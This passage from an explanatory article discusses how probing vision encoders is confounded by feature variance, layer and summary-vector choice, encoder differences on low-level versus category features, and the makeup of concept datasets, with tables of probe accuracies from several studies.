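If colour and object category each have a variance of 1, each accounts for half of this distance. If the category variance grows to 19 in a later layer and the colour variance stays at 1, colour's share falls to 5 per cent. Neighbours will then mostly share a category and rarely a colour. A linear probe can still read colour as well as before, provided that the noise in the colour direction is even smaller than the colour variance.

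*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found that some features can explain much more of the variance in a network's layer than others, even when the network has learned them all equally well. One small network received 32 zeros and ones and gave two answers. The easy answer copied one input, while the hard one depended on whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The network gave both answers perfectly on new data. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature nevertheless explained over 50 per cent of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one about 5 per cent.

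The hard feature was easy to miss in these activations. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still gave the easy answer perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions. Yet the network used both features, since shifting the activations along either feature's direction reversed that feature's answer without changing the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders may also miss such features, because their training favours reproducing the largest variations. A weak colour feature in a late layer might therefore be missing from an annotated list of features.

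There are two main proposed reasons for the imbalance between easy and hard features. Networks learn easy features first, and a hard feature can take several forms, which spreads its variance over more directions. Training the network on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it.

However, simple features don't always account for more variance. When networks were trained to name an object's colour, texture and shape, colour accounted for the most variance in the final pooling layer of ordinary convolutional networks. Shape accounted for the most in ResNets, which add each block's input to its output, even though they also learned colour first. When the images contained three objects and the labels had only two values, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in ResNets too. Researchers therefore need to measure a feature's variance in the model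 they are studying. They can do so by predicting the activations from the labels with a linear regression and calculating the share of variance it explains.

The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* shows how large the disagreement can be. Its images combine photographs of objects with 1,000 painting styles. In the late layers of five vision transformers, the image with the most similar class token had the same style less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained a linear map that reduced the class token from 768 numbers to 256 and moved images of the same style closer together. Afterwards, the nearest image shared the style about 88 per cent of the time. The map received only the class token, so the token must have contained a good deal of information about style, although the map may have learned some of the grouping from the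 labels.

Linear probes can also miss relationships that a measure based on neighbours picks up, as they did for sets of textures in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*. This can happen, for example, when yellow objects form many small clusters scattered among objects of other colours. Each yellow object then has yellow neighbours, but no flat boundary separates all the yellow objects from the rest.

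### Combining layers and choosing a summary vector

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) gave one probe access to every layer of a vision transformer. They took two vectors from each layer, the class token and the average of the patch vectors, so a 12-layer model provides 24. Their attentive probe learns how much weight to give each vector and passes the weighted mix to a linear classifier. They tested it on nine versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised transformers, with 20 image datasets.

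The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy for each label, so a common label counts no more than a rare one. On average, the attentive probe scored 5.54 points higher than a linear probe on the last layer's class token.

The table shows six of the datasets. The last column applies the correction from above, with the linear probe's accuracy as the baseline.

| Dataset | Linear probe, last class token | Gain, all vectors of last layer | Gain, summaries of all layers | Errors removed by using all layers |
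|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 99.3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 85.5% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 23% |
| Textures (DTD) | 76.0% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 17% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 93.9% | 3.4 | 4.4 | 72% |
| Facial expressions (FER2013) | 59.1% | 7.7 | 10.1 | 25% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 56.1% | 30.3 | 27.3 | 62% |

Using earlier layers gave the largest raw gain on house numbers, but an attentive probe on all the vectors of the last layer alone did better still. The last layer evidently contained the digits, but the class token failed to summarise them. Textures and facial expressions are better evidence for using earlier layers, because combining all layers scored higher on them than using all the vectors of the last layer.

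Some of the 5.54 points come from the more flexible probe. When Ciernik and colleagues gave the attentive probe only the last layer's class token and patch average, it gained 1.84 points on average. Access to earlier layers therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement.

The probe learned to rely on the last layers for everyday objects and pets, and more on the middle layers for satellite images and facial expressions. It gave little weight to class tokens from early layers but used patch averages from a much wider range of layers.

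This difference has a large effect on profiles for colour, because before the first layer the patch average preserves the image's mean colour and the class token contains no information about the image. Two researchers probing the same model may therefore correctly report different trends, with colour becoming more decodable with depth in the class token, but starting out perfectly decodable in the patch averages and staying the same or getting worse later.

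The choice of summary can also favour one encoder over another. CLIP, DINOv2 and supervised transformers use the class token in their training objectives, but MAE does not, so more of MAE's information may remain in the patches. Comparing CLIP and MAE by their class tokens would then put MAE at a disadvantage.

Layers may need averaging as well. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* averages adjacent blocks of Swin-V2 to get 12 points, matching the other encoders' 12 layers. This averaging may hide a sharp change between two neighbouring blocks.

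### Which encoder is best depends on the feature

The feature level can change how encoders rank, even when the images and probes are the same. Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023), in *Substance or Style*, tested six encoders on ImageNet photographs. One set of probes, small networks with one hidden layer, named the object's category. Others identified which of 30 edits the researchers had made to the image, including blur, noise, hue changes and overlaid text. These probes also had a label for unedited images.

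In another test, the probes had to assign edits to ten broad groups, and 15 of the edits were not in the training data. The last two columns of the table show the results for new kinds of noise and new painting styles. All figures are percentages.

| Encoder | Object category | Known edits | New noise | New styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 84.6 | 96.5 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| ALIGN | 84.2 | 96.7 | 85.7 | 69.6 |
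| Supervised | 77.8 | 94.1 | 61.1 | 41.9 |
| CAN | 76.0 | 98.3 | 86.3 | 49.3 |
| SimCLR | 74.5 | 93.1 | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| MAE | 70.1 | 97.7 | 94.7 | 28.9 |

Of the six models, CLIP ranks first on categories and fourth on known edits, while MAE ranks last on categories and second on known edits. The two rankings are almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.14). "Low-level" is also too broad a term here, since MAE is the best at recognising new noise and the worst at recognising new styles.

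The encoders differ in architecture, training data and vector length, so we can't tell from the full table which difference matters. CAN, SimCLR and MAE allow a cleaner comparison because Rashtchian and colleagues trained all three with the same architecture on the same 300 million images. SimCLR does better than MAE on categories but worse on known edits. MAE learns to fill in missing patches, which requires local detail. SimCLR learns to give similar vectors to differently cropped and coloured versions of a photograph, which works against keeping such detail.

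SimCLR's probe classified 45 per cent of images with one particular change of hue as unedited. Detecting such an edit requires information about both the visible colour and the object's usual colour. Purple grass is recognisable as edited because grass is rarely purple, but a green mug turned red looks like any other red mug. The probe's errors may therefore come from weak information about either visible colour or the colours that objects normally have.

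A single layer can make a big difference to these results. SimCLR's final projection shortens its vectors from 1,024 numbers to 128. A linear probe identified 88.2 per cent of the known edits just before this step and 72.2 per cent after it. A larger probe reached 82.8 per cent on the shorter vectors. If the comparison had used SimCLR's final output, the model would have seemed to hold much less information about edits.

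The supervised transformer was trained only to name categories, yet a probe identified edits from its output with 94.1 per cent accuracy. This suggests that classifiers don't necessarily discard low-level information. CLIP's vectors can also contain information about both categories and edits. When Rashtchian and colleagues trained one small network to predict both from these vectors, its accuracy on categories was 84.4 per cent, compared with 84.6 per cent for a network trained on categories alone.

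### The choice of concept dataset

The images and labels used for probing can affect a comparison as much as the model does. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that explanations of the same model differed greatly when they came from different labelled datasets. Many of the concepts were also harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If a probe does badly on "striped", the model may lack the concept, or the labels may be too inconsistent for any probe to learn it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn, but in comparisons across feature levels this rule favours colours over more complex properties.

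The collection behind *Network Dissection* shows how feature level and dataset can become confused. It combines several sources:

| Type of label | Number of labels | Average images per label | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Calculated from pixels |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | A collection of texture photographs |
| Object | 584 | 491 | Two collections of annotated scenes |

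A probe trained on this collection would have about 120 times as many examples for a typical colour as for a typical object. The colour labels would also be free of human disagreement, because a program assigns them by a fixed rule. These differences in the data could entirely explain why a probe scores better on colour than on objects. Texture and object scores would differ partly because the texture photographs show surfaces and the object photographs show whole scenes.

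The available labels also suited some layers better than others. Bau and colleagues took units that people had found interpretable and asked people whether the automatic label described what each unit responded to. These raters accepted 37 per cent of the labels in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth. Many early units responded to something recognisable for which the collection had no good label, so counting matched concepts underestimates how many units in the early layers are interpretable.

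To avoid these problems, researchers can label one set of photographs for colour, texture and object category, and train every probe on the same number of examples per label. They can then repeat the comparison on a second set from another source. If a ranking of encoders appears in only one set, it may be due to the photographs in that set.
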